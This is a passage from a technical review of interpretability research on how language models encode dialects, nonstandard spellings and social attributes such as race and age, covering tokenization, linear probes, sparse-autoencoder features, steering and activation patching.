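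A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens worked best for tasks that depend on meaning, and one of 64,000 worked best for tasks that depend on form, although most differences were small. Models that divided texts into more tokens tended to do worse on meaning (a correlation of −0.45) and better on form (0.37). Wegmann and colleagues suggest that shorter tokens can help a model recognise patterns of form, such as the difference between a final "in" and a final "ing". Splitting "doin" might therefore make the dropped g easier to detect.

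One task was to identify which of six varieties of English a text was written in. Scores stayed between 88.2 and 88.8 out of 100 as the vocabulary grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They fell to 77.5 only when the tokenizer skipped the usual first step of dividing text into word-like units. Models can evidently learn to recognise a variety with many different tokenizers. However, a program generated these texts by rule, and its regular patterns may be easier to learn than real usage.

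### Putting the pieces back together

A split at the input may also disappear within a few layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models rebuild words from their pieces. They took words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor", and split them artificially. They then measured the cosine similarity between the late hidden state at the last piece and the one the model produces for the intact word. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

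cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Llama 2 7B, "po" followed by "or" had a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but "err" followed by "or" had a similarity of only 0.48 with "error".

Busigin and Pinter used *activation patching*, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, to find out which components do the rebuilding. They copied the output of the second layer's attention heads from successful words into failed words that ended in the same piece. This moved the late hidden state 53% of the way towards the successful word. Other experiments showed that the MLP in the same layer then combines this signal with the last piece. Across twelve models, this process happened mostly within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

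When rebuilding fails, the model can process the text incorrectly. Given "advance" followed by "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word like "draft" or "diet". Such failures could make an unconventional spelling harder to process, but they wouldn't explain why a model links it to youth or carelessness.

Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as a single token, and "workin" may not exist as one. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) included words outside the vocabulary and found that 23% of multi-token words could never be decoded from the hidden states of their last token. A model might rebuild "workin" as a form of "working", treat it as a separate word, or never fully combine its tokens. Comparing the hidden states of the two spellings layer by layer would show which of these happens in a given model.

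Models can also spell out most tokens accurately, even though their input doesn't show the individual letters. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), they get the first letter from the token's initial vector and rely increasingly on higher layers for later letters. A model may therefore be able to detect that "workin" is "working" without the g, even when the two spellings share no tokens.

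### Probing for a language variety

After these early layers, researchers can no longer read the cue from the list of tokens and need a tool for finding it in the hidden states. The usual choice is a *linear probe*, the kind of classifier that *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used. With y = 1 for African American English and y = 0 for Standard American English, its formula is

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

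where h is a hidden state. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to minimise the error on labelled examples,

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

while the language model itself stays unchanged. The vector w gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and texts further along it look more like African American English to the probe. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the property for itself from raw information in the hidden state.

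*The Dialect Tax* trained such a probe on the hidden state at the point where each model gives its answer. With ordinary tokens, the probe identified the variety of the question with 99.0% to 100% accuracy in all nine models. With character input, accuracy fell to 86.4% in the smallest Gemma model and stayed at 94.5% or higher in the other eight. Information about the variety is therefore still present without the usual token boundaries, including at the end of the prompt, where a social judgement would have to use it.

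Accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish 26 varieties of Arabic in two older multilingual models. The probes were right 15% to 25% of the time, compared with 3.84% for guessing, which is still evidence that the models encode the variety. The probes had to classify single tokens, many of which must occur in several varieties. A hidden state at the end of a question can contain information from the whole text, so the 99% figure partly reflects an easier problem.

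### Similar hidden states that a probe can separate

*The Dialect Tax* also compared the two versions of each text at every layer by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in each version and calculating the cosine similarity between the averages. Similarity was low at the input, where the tokens differ, then rose quickly and stayed high through the middle layers before falling near the output. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers represent mostly the shared meaning, while the last layers prepare to predict the next word, which differs between varieties.

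The same curve appeared when the researchers added random typos, changed the capitalization or translated the text into another language. The curve seems to reflect how these models process any two texts with the same meaning, so it reveals little about dialect in particular.

The high similarity may seem to conflict with the probe's near-perfect accuracy, but the two measure different things. Suppose the hidden state for the standard version is a vector h of length 1, and the dialect version adds a small amount δ in a perpendicular direction u:

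h′ = h + δu

cos(h, h′) = 1 / √(1 + δ²)

If δ is 0.1, the similarity is 0.995. A probe that reads only the direction u can still separate the two varieties perfectly, as long as other differences between texts move the hidden state along u by much less than 0.1. This is possible because a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates its classes, while cosine similarity combines all directions. A social judgement could depend on a similarly small difference, which an average over the whole vector would hide.

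### Stated and unstated information about users

A model that recognises a language variety does not necessarily represent a social attribute. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used probes to read four such attributes (age, gender, race and socio-economic status), covering 13 groups in total. They simulated 14,000 conversations between users and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B).

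The researchers trained the probes only on opening messages. Some messages stated the user's group ("I am a 16-year-old"), and the probes had to learn those that didn't as a separate class. After each message, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and took the hidden states from there. The probes reached 100% accuracy on these messages within the first half of the layers.

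The researchers then applied the probes to longer conversations. When users stated their group and then discussed neutral topics, the probes could usually still detect the group. After six more exchanges, the probes for Llama were still over 90% accurate for every attribute, while the OLMo probe's accuracy for age had dropped to 67%.

In other conversations, users never stated their group but mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with one. The probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers when asked directly about the user's attributes, but indirect questions sometimes led them to reveal the assumption. For example, when a user asked for a story about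 a festival from "my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could affect the probes' predictions even when users had stated their gender. When a user stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probes for Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

The probes were trained on explicit statements, so they couldn't have learned a shortcut from "miso soup" to "Asian". The model's hidden states must have shifted in a similar direction for "miso soup" as for an explicit statement. The comparison with neutral conversations is essential because the probes became less reliable on text unlike their training data. For example, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" in neutral conversations, although nothing in the text suggested it.

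The added sentence prompts the model to guess the user's race or age, so the results show what a model represents when it is about to guess, and perhaps not what it represents in an ordinary conversation. All the unstated cues were topics, so Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test whether a spelling or a dialect shifts the hidden states in the same way.

### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

A probe can be accurate because the text makes the answer obvious. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on short strings of letters and words from the same conversations, without using a language model, and it reached 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written those conversations while playing users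 of a given group, so the text contained many clues to the user's group. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether Llama represents its users.

Garg proposes placing each probe between a *floor*, the score that simple features of the text can achieve, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible from the full input:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is the share of the possible improvement over the text alone that a probe achieves. Probes that predicted the location of places around the world from the hidden states of a large Llama 2 model scored 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Predictions from only the letters in the place names scored 0.61. U is therefore (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77, so the hidden states contain most of the location information that the letters don't provide.

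Language variants are very easy to identify from the tokens alone. Anyone can tell "workin" from "working" by the letters, so a probe that does the same shows only that the model has kept the difference. Whole varieties are nearly as easy to identify, since a list of words and phrases will pick out many texts in African American English. *The Dialect Tax* compares its probes only with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A classifier that used only the tokens would have been a more demanding baseline, and it might well have been about as accurate as the probes.

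Topic is another possible shortcut. Wegmann and colleagues had planned to include tasks that predict a writer's age and location, but dropped them because simple classifiers relied heavily on content words. A probe for age could likewise succeed by detecting mentions of homework or pensions. Matched texts prevent this. In the paired questions in *The Dialect Tax*, for example, every topic appears equally often in both varieties, so a classifier can't use topic to tell them apart.

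Even with matched content, a probe may memorise particular words. Researchers can check this by testing it on held-out words. For example, they might train a probe for dropped g's on "doin" and "talkin" and test it on "workin". Success would suggest that the hidden states represent the pattern and not just a list of familiar spellings, especially if the probe did not respond to words like "cabin", which end in *-in* but have no dropped g.

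Researchers can also check a probe with shuffled labels. They assign each word an arbitrary label, so that "doin" might always count as 1 and "talkin" as 0, and retrain the probe. If it learns these labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise. Garg notes that earlier researchers also obtained high accuracy from networks with random weights, which is another reason to compare a trained model with an untrained one.

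A probe could pass all of these controls and still read information that has no effect on the model's answer, as happened with many of the features in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Testing whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the hidden states.

### A proposed test with spelling pairs

The controls suggest a sharper test of whether a spelling changes the social attributes that a model encodes, though none of the studies above ran it. Researchers could train a probe on a social attribute using only conventionally spelled text, then measure how far an unconventional spelling moves the hidden state in the direction the probe has learned.

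The training texts would need labels from a source other than readers' impressions or a model's ratings. For age, researchers could use texts whose writers' ages are on record. For carefulness, they could ask the same people to write some messages in a hurry and to revise others, then label each message by the instructions given for it.

The researchers would have to correct the spelling in every training text, since otherwise the carefulness probe would learn to detect typos. They would also have to balance topic and formality. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formal language often correlates with older writers in natural data, and it uses texts whose writers' recorded ages differ from what the style suggests. Without texts like these, a probe for age might detect formality instead.

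The next step would be to apply the probe to the 70 pairs of tweets from Nguyen and Rosseel. If cᵢ is the conventional version of tweet i and uᵢ the unconventional one, the shift is

Δᵢ = [w · h(cᵢ) + b] − [w · h(uᵢ) + b] = w · [h(cᵢ) − h(uᵢ)]

The constant b cancels out. Researchers would then calculate the rank correlation between these shifts and the human difference scores for the same pairs. They should use the raw value w · h + b rather than the probability, because σ flattens differences near 0 and 1.

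In the human ratings, typos such as "certianly" lowered age estimates less than the other types of spelling did, but lowered perceived carefulness more. Typos should therefore shift the age probe less than the other types do, and the carefulness probe more. If both probes only picked up a general signal for unconventional spelling, they would rank the types in the same order.

The test would need two comparisons. The first is a classifier trained on only the tokens of the same corrected texts. It would never have seen "2morrow", so its output should show little relation to the human scores. A strong result from the probe would then have to come from what the language model had learned about the spelling. Probes can transfer in this way. In Garg's analysis, probes for whether a statement is true were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. They were 97%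 accurate, while a classifier that used only the wording was at chance. The second comparison is Nguyen and Rosseel's set of pseudowords, for which the relation to human scores should disappear.

With only seventy pairs, a correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.46, and the real uncertainty would be greater because each word appears in two tweets. More words would help, particularly for age, on which people agree least.

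A probe that reads one tweet at a time should also be compared with the model's ratings of single tweets. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated tweets separately, its difference scores had a correlation of only 0.102 with people's, against 0.579 when it saw both versions together. If a probe on single tweets did much better than 0.102, the hidden states would contain distinctions between spellings that don't appear in the model's ratings. If it did no better, the stronger result for pairs would probably depend on a comparison that the model makes only when both spellings are in the prompt.

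A weak correlation would have more than one explanation, because writers' real ages can differ from the ages readers imagine. A model might represent the stereotype of a young writer in a different direction from the traits of actual young writers. Researchers could check this by training a second probe on explicit statements of age, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, and applying it to the same pairs. If only the second probe matched the human scores, the model would associate the spelling more with the stereotype of a teenager than with the way teenagers write.

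## Neurons, sparse features and directions for language varieties

A probe can show that a model's hidden states differ between two language varieties, but not how the network stores the difference. A few neurons might respond only to one variety, or thousands might each contribute a little to a shared pattern. Researchers trying to explain a model's social judgements can inspect a few neurons and switch them off one by one. A pattern spread over many neurons may be harder to isolate, because it can overlap with patterns for topic, tone or social group.

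### Three ways to divide up a hidden state

A *neuron* is one of the units inside an MLP. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, write the MLP's output as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) vⱼ

The neuron adds a fixed vector vⱼ to the hidden state, scaled by its activation aⱼ(x), which depends on the input. A neuron for a dialect would be active on text in that dialect and inactive elsewhere. In practice, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

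A *direction* can combine the effects of many neurons. The simplest way to find one is to take a *difference of means*. Researchers collect N pairs of texts, with dᵢ in a dialect and sᵢ in the standard variety, and average the differences between their hidden states:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(dᵢ) − h(sᵢ)]

Because the two texts in a pair mean the same thing, most of the effect of content cancels out. *Steering* then adds the direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

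h′ = h + αv

α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. If the output becomes more dialectal, the direction affects what the model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) steers with a direction for that dialect.

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for meaningful directions without labelled pairs. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state h as a long list of features f and then rebuilds h from the list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two steps, which with the common ReLU function are

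f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features, for example

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A hidden state has a few thousand entries and the list can have more than 100,000, but the penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt hidden state. Researchers can therefore steer with a sparse feature just as they do with a difference of means.

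### Dialect neurons in Arabic models

Arabic is a useful test case because its spoken dialects share much of their vocabulary and grammar with each other and with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) searched for dialect neurons in two models built for Arabic, ALLaM (7 billion parameters) and Fanar (9 billion). It used translations of the same sentences into Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut, Aleppo, Doha and Riyadh.

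For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in variety k on which its activation was above zero. They divided these seven shares by their sum, so that the results p′ₖ added up to one, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Low entropy indicates a selective neuron. A neuron active in only one variety has an entropy of 0, one equally active in two varieties and silent in the rest has an entropy of log 2 (about 0.69), and one equally active in all seven has an entropy of log 7 (about 1.95). But a neuron that fired on a single token in the whole collection would also have an entropy of 0, so Elozeiri and colleagues kept only neurons in the lowest 1% for entropy that were also in the top 5% for activation frequency in at least one variety.

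The selected neurons made up less than 1% of the total, and most were near the output. Layers 29 to 31 of ALLaM's 32 layers contained 69.5% of them, and layers 37 to 41 of Fanar's 42 contained 50.6%. Elozeiri and colleagues infer that these neurons help the model choose dialect words as it writes more than they help it recognise spellings in the input. The models also represent dialect in earlier layers. At layer 16, average hidden states for ten cities already formed a rough map of the region, with Beirut near Aleppo and Rabat near Tunis.

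The researchers measured the overlap between two varieties by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for either. The overlap between two dialects averaged 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, compared with only 0.09 and 0.14 between a dialect and Modern Standard Arabic. Many of the neurons therefore seem to respond to something dialects have in common, such as informality or words that rarely appear in formal writing, and fewer distinguish one dialect from another.

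### How much of the dialect direction the neurons cover

Elozeiri and colleagues also calculated a difference-of-means direction for each dialect and asked how much of it the selected neurons could produce. Any combination of the neurons' output vectors lies in a subspace S of the hidden states. The coverage of a direction v is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

ρ = ‖proj_S(v)‖² / ‖v‖²

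If ρ were 100%, changing the activations of the selected neurons could reproduce the whole direction. Combined across layers, ρ ranged from 4.7% for Riyadh in Fanar to 20.6% for Cairo in ALLaM.

Even these figures overstate the neurons' importance, because any set of neurons will cover part of a direction by chance. In a space of d dimensions, k random vectors cover k/d of any direction on average. To account for this, the researchers compared each set with 1,000 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

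| Model and dialect | Selected neurons | Random neurons (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Cairo | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| ALLaM, Rabat | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| ALLaM, Riyadh | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Fanar, Cairo | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Fanar, Rabat | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| Fanar, Riyadh | 4.7% | 2.9% |

In Fanar, the selected neurons covered significantly more than random ones for all six dialects. In ALLaM, the difference was significant only for Cairo and Beirut. ALLaM's selected neurons for Rabat seemed to be among the most important in the study, but random neurons covered almost as much.

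Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that most dialect information is distributed beyond the selected neurons, but their method also contributes to the low coverage figures. The entropy score records whether a neuron is active but not how strongly, so it misses neurons that fire in every variety but more strongly in one. Coverage at each layer also counts only that layer's selected neurons, although the hidden state includes everything added by earlier layers. A different selection method might find a larger share of the direction in individual neurons.

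### Steering with neurons and with directions

The researchers then used both representations to change what the models wrote. For neuron steering, they multiplied the activations of a dialect's neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. For vector steering, they added the dialect direction to the hidden states at one layer, usually for the first 30 tokens of the answer. They calculated this direction from dialect sentences placed where the model's answer would go, so it represented writing in a dialect more than reading it.

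When the prompt was already in the target dialect, neuron steering sometimes helped. Arabic-speaking annotators rated the authenticity of the dialect from 1 to 5. For ALLaM's answers in Egyptian Arabic, the average rose from 2.86 without steering to 3.39 with neuron steering and 4.32 with vector steering. For Saudi Arabic, neuron steering lowered the average slightly, from 1.67 to 1.54, while vector steering raised it to 3.36. Vector steering made Fanar's Moroccan Arabic more authentic (from 1.46 to 3.26) but much less fluent (from 3.86 to 2.18).

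The two steering methods differed more when prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic. Neuron steering received the lowest possible authenticity score for every dialect. With vector steering, ALLaM answered in dialect despite the standard prompt and scored 4.11 for Egyptian and 4.00 for Moroccan, according to an automated judge. The effect was much weaker in Fanar, which scored 2.23 for Egyptian and only 1.12 for Saudi.

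Elozeiri and colleagues attribute the failure of neuron steering to the neurons' low coverage. Another, simpler reason may be that neuron steering multiplies activations, which has no effect if a standard prompt leaves the dialect neurons at zero. Vector steering adds the dialect pattern whatever the prompt contains. A fairer comparison would set each neuron to its usual activation on dialect text. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a distributed direction is enough to produce dialect, but not that the neurons can't produce it.

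### Slang features shared across languages

Hidden states for a dialect contain information about its words as well as its social character. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, tried to separate informality from vocabulary by choosing words with both a literal and a slang sense, so that the register changes while the written form stays the same. "Sick" can describe an ill person or an impressive car, and "fire" can mean a blaze or praise a film. Nguyen and Rosseel's tweets have the reverse design, using different forms with the same meaning, such as "working" and "workin".

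The dataset contained 130 such words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, in more than 8,000 labelled examples. The researchers ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT and used public sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features to analyse the hidden states of the target words at layers 9 and 20. They scored each feature i by how much more often it was active on slang:

Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal)

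The researchers listed the 100 highest-scoring features for each language. Most appeared on only one list, but 9 features at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20 appeared on all three. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than 7. Gemma therefore has some features that respond to slang in all three languages and many more that are specific to one or two.

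No single feature reliably detected slang. For one feature at layer 20, 96.6% of the tokens that activated it were slang, but it was active on only 24% of the slang tokens. Others were active on more than 85% of the slang but also on many literal uses. Informality, like Arabic dialect, seems to be spread over several units.

To test whether the shared features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten layer-20 features and steered the model with that average. The model completed 20 openings, such as "I think that...", in nine languages at six steering strengths, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. Stronger steering made the text less formal in every language, with correlations between steering strength and formality ranging from −0.33 to −0.51. Six of the languages, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, had not been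 used to choose the features. In these six, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Steering with random features did not produce the same shift.

The model often used slang from the language it was writing in, such as a Russian word for "awesome", rather than just translating English expressions. But about 10% of completions switched language, mostly to English, so the shared features may be partly tied to English. The formality scores are also approximate, because their correlation with human ratings was only 0.62 in the four languages people checked.

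The design controls the target word but not the rest of the sentence. In one slang example, "My car's got fresh 20's, they look sick!", the words around "sick" are also informal, and attention can carry information about them to the hidden state of "sick". The slang sense also tends to express approval. Kialy and colleagues accept that informality can't be fully separated from meaning and emotion, and note that slang is only one part of informal register. Their results come from one model. Researchers could use the existing autoencoders to test whether the same features respond to "workin" or "2morrow" in an otherwise neutral tweet.

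### A feature for Black patients

Other researchers have looked for representations of the social groups that language varieties can evoke. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) analysed hospital discharge notes for patients recorded as Black or white. They trained a probe to predict race from the sparse features of two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters). Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other information.

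In both models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients in the United States. More troublingly, it responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration, which reflects stereotypes about crime. By itself, this feature distinguished notes for Black patients from notes for white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

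Ahsan and Wallace then increased the feature's activation while each model read 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked the model to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain its answer. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing the activation of a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the explanations gave race as a reason.

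The comparison with the white feature is good evidence that the Black feature can affect this judgement. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the steering strength partly because it increased the number of "Yes" answers while keeping the text natural. The prompt also made the model write the patient's race before giving its judgement, so the judgement may have followed from the words "African American" in the model's own output and not directly from the feature.

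Switching off race features gave mixed results. When the smaller model wrote stories about patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Setting the Black feature to zero lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models real patient notes or detailed cases and asked yes-or-no questions about diagnosis or pain treatment. Switching off seven to nine race features changed the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No" by at most 2.9%. They suggest that race may be more localised in simple tasks, and more spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones.

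### Direct and indirect cues to race

Hu and colleagues compared how Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B handle direct and indirect mentions of a patient's race in sentences from clinical notes. Direct mentions stated the patient's race, while indirect mentions suggested it through a language or country, for instance by saying that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

The researchers trained separate probes on the two kinds of mention, which gave a direction for each group. To interpret a direction, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix to see which tokens scored highest. Directions from direct mentions gave high scores to general labels such as "Asian" and "African". Those from indirect mentions gave high scores to places, such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for Black patients and "Russia" and "Moscow" for white patients. The Russian associations reflect the data, in which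 Russian was the most common language among the white patients with indirect mentions.

Hu and colleagues then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output vectors pointed in similar directions. The two searches found partly overlapping sets of neurons. In Llama, for example, both found a neuron that favours "African" and "Afro". Some neurons had historical or offensive associations. One in Qwen, found through direct mentions of Black patients, favours "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

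To test the neurons' effects, the researchers asked each model to infer a patient's race from an indirect mention. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen's most common error was the same, while Mistral's was to classify white patients as Black. The researchers then made the activations of the neurons for the wrongly chosen group strongly negative, multiplying positive values by −5 and negative values by 5, to push the hidden state away from that group. Changing the neurons found through direct mentions corrected all of these errors in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama, although Qwen had made only 27 such errors and Mistral 16.

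Changing the neurons found through indirect mentions helped less, even though the sentences contained only indirect cues. In Llama, the indirect neurons for Asian patients had positive average activations on these sentences, while the direct neurons had negative ones, yet changing the direct neurons had more effect. A neuron's activation is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct neurons are closely tied to producing racial labels. If so, the intervention may have worked mainly by making the word "Asian" a less likely answer, without changing how the model interpreted the patient's language or country.

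### What a feature's label leaves out

These studies depend on labels such as "Black" or "informal". Researchers usually name a sparse feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to summarise them. The label describes the inputs that activate the feature, but not necessarily how the feature affects the output.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. A feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% across the range of steering strengths that left the model's other abilities largely intact. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although it did not necessarily respond to discussions of age. A feature labelled as opposition to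 abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while one labelled as concern about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) later found the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the model that Kialy and colleagues used. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, they asked ten AI agents to find features for 20 concepts at the same two layers. They scored each feature from 0 to 100 on how well it separated texts about the concept from other texts, and on how much steering with it introduced the concept. The best agent's features averaged 92.9 for separation, but no agent averaged more than 31.5 for steering. Features chosen by human experts showed a smaller gap, with 98.9 for separation and 57.8 for steering.

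Some of the agents' failures were simple mistakes. Claude Opus 5's feature for Portuguese responded more strongly to an English sentence than to its Portuguese translation, and steering with it produced no Portuguese. In a case closer to the problem of spelling, a candidate feature for cats was active on sentences about cats but even more active on "Copycat killer", because it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal. Similarly, a feature that researchers labelled "casual writing" because it responded to "workin" and "doin" could be detecting a word ending, in which case it would stay inactive on casual sentences without dropped g's.

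A feature's label can also be accurate at one steering strength and wrong at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it whose top examples contained disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Moderate steering in the negative direction reduced this to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which could not have been predicted from the label. The text remained fluent, so general breakdown does not explain the change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 features in a small Qwen model and found no other coherent switch of this kind, partly because strong steering had already degraded that model's text. It is therefore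 unclear how often such switches occur.

Even a label that describes a feature's inputs may not transfer to another type of text. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" on a public website responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Labels based on general web text could be just as misleading for African American English or teenagers' messages if the examples behind them contained little of either. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) labelled features in a specialised model, but steering with them caused more unintended changes to the model's reports than intended ones.

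The problem affects the studies of language and race to different degrees. Kialy and colleagues confirmed by steering that their features changed the formality of the text, and Ahsan and Wallace did the same for the race stated in the model's output. Those tests support the labels as descriptions of these effects, but they don't show that the slang features make a model rate a writer lower, or that the Black feature has no other effects. Hu and colleagues named neurons by the tokens they promote, which is closer to an effect on the output, but their interventions still showed that neither these names nor the neurons' activations were reliable guides to the neurons' influence.

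### Evidence about varieties and evidence about groups

The Arabic and slang studies concern how models represent ways of writing. Steering changed the model's own style in both, but neither study tested how the model judges writers. The health-care and race-cue studies concern social groups. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, also concerns social groups, and uses BBQ to compute steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias, including age, gender and race. In Hu and colleagues' sentences, a clinician states in ordinary English that a patient speaks Russian or Spanish, so the text mentions the patient's language but is not written in a variety the patient uses.

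None of these studies traces the link between a written variety and a social group inside a model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares the bias that follows from dialect with the bias that follows from a stated user profile, but only in the models' outputs. It therefore remains unknown whether the stereotypes Hofmann and colleagues found depend on a representation of Black people or come directly from features of the dialect.

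Researchers already have most of what they need to look for the connection. They could run Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs of tweets through Gemma-2-9B and compare how strongly Ahsan and Wallace's Black feature activates on the two versions in each pair. Both versions have the same content, so a mention of the police or drugs could not explain a difference. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with Appalachian English and random typos, in case the feature responds to any nonstandard text.

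Researchers could also compare two difference-of-means directions, one computed from the paired tweets and the other from sentences that differ only in whether they describe a Black or a white person. Unrelated directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular. In Kialy and colleagues' study, the average absolute cosine similarity between the shared slang features and random features was below 0.02. A similarity well above that between the two directions would suggest that the variety and the group share part of their representation, provided that directions for other nonstandard varieties were less similar to the race direction.

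## Testing causes by changing activations

Even if a model's directions for African American English and for Black people were similar, the model might not use either to judge a writer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs.

If researchers erase the difference between "workin" and "working" from the hidden states and the carefulness rating for "workin" rises, the rating depended on that difference. If the rating stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

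### Information with little effect on answers

A model can represent social attributes well internally and still barely use them in what it writes. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, and asked it to predict their answers to Pew opinion surveys. In some attention heads, the distances between groups resembled the real differences in their answers, with a corrected correlation of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

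Robbani also copied activations from one group's run into another's. The effect was clearest for one of the attribute combinations that the model represented least faithfully, while the most faithfully represented combination showed no reliable effect at any single layer.

An intervention can also fail because it is poorly targeted. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a classifier could predict from an agent's hidden states how settled the agent was on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. The researchers then added a direction associated with a particular action. The agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. But the researchers had no direction known to work in this model, so they could not check whether the method itself was at fault.

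### Activation patching

Busigin and Pinter used *activation patching*, which copies internal values between runs, to study how models rebuild split words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the method into three runs. For a dropped g, they would be:

1. The clean run, in which the model reads "We're working on it" and the researchers save its internal values.
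2. The corrupted run, in which it reads "We're workin on it". "Corrupted" is the technical term for the changed prompt and implies nothing about the spelling.
3. The patched run, in which it reads "We're workin on it" again, but the researchers replace one internal value with the one they saved.

The output needs a score, such as the logit of "careful" minus the logit of "careless". The share of the effect that the patch restores is then

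restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

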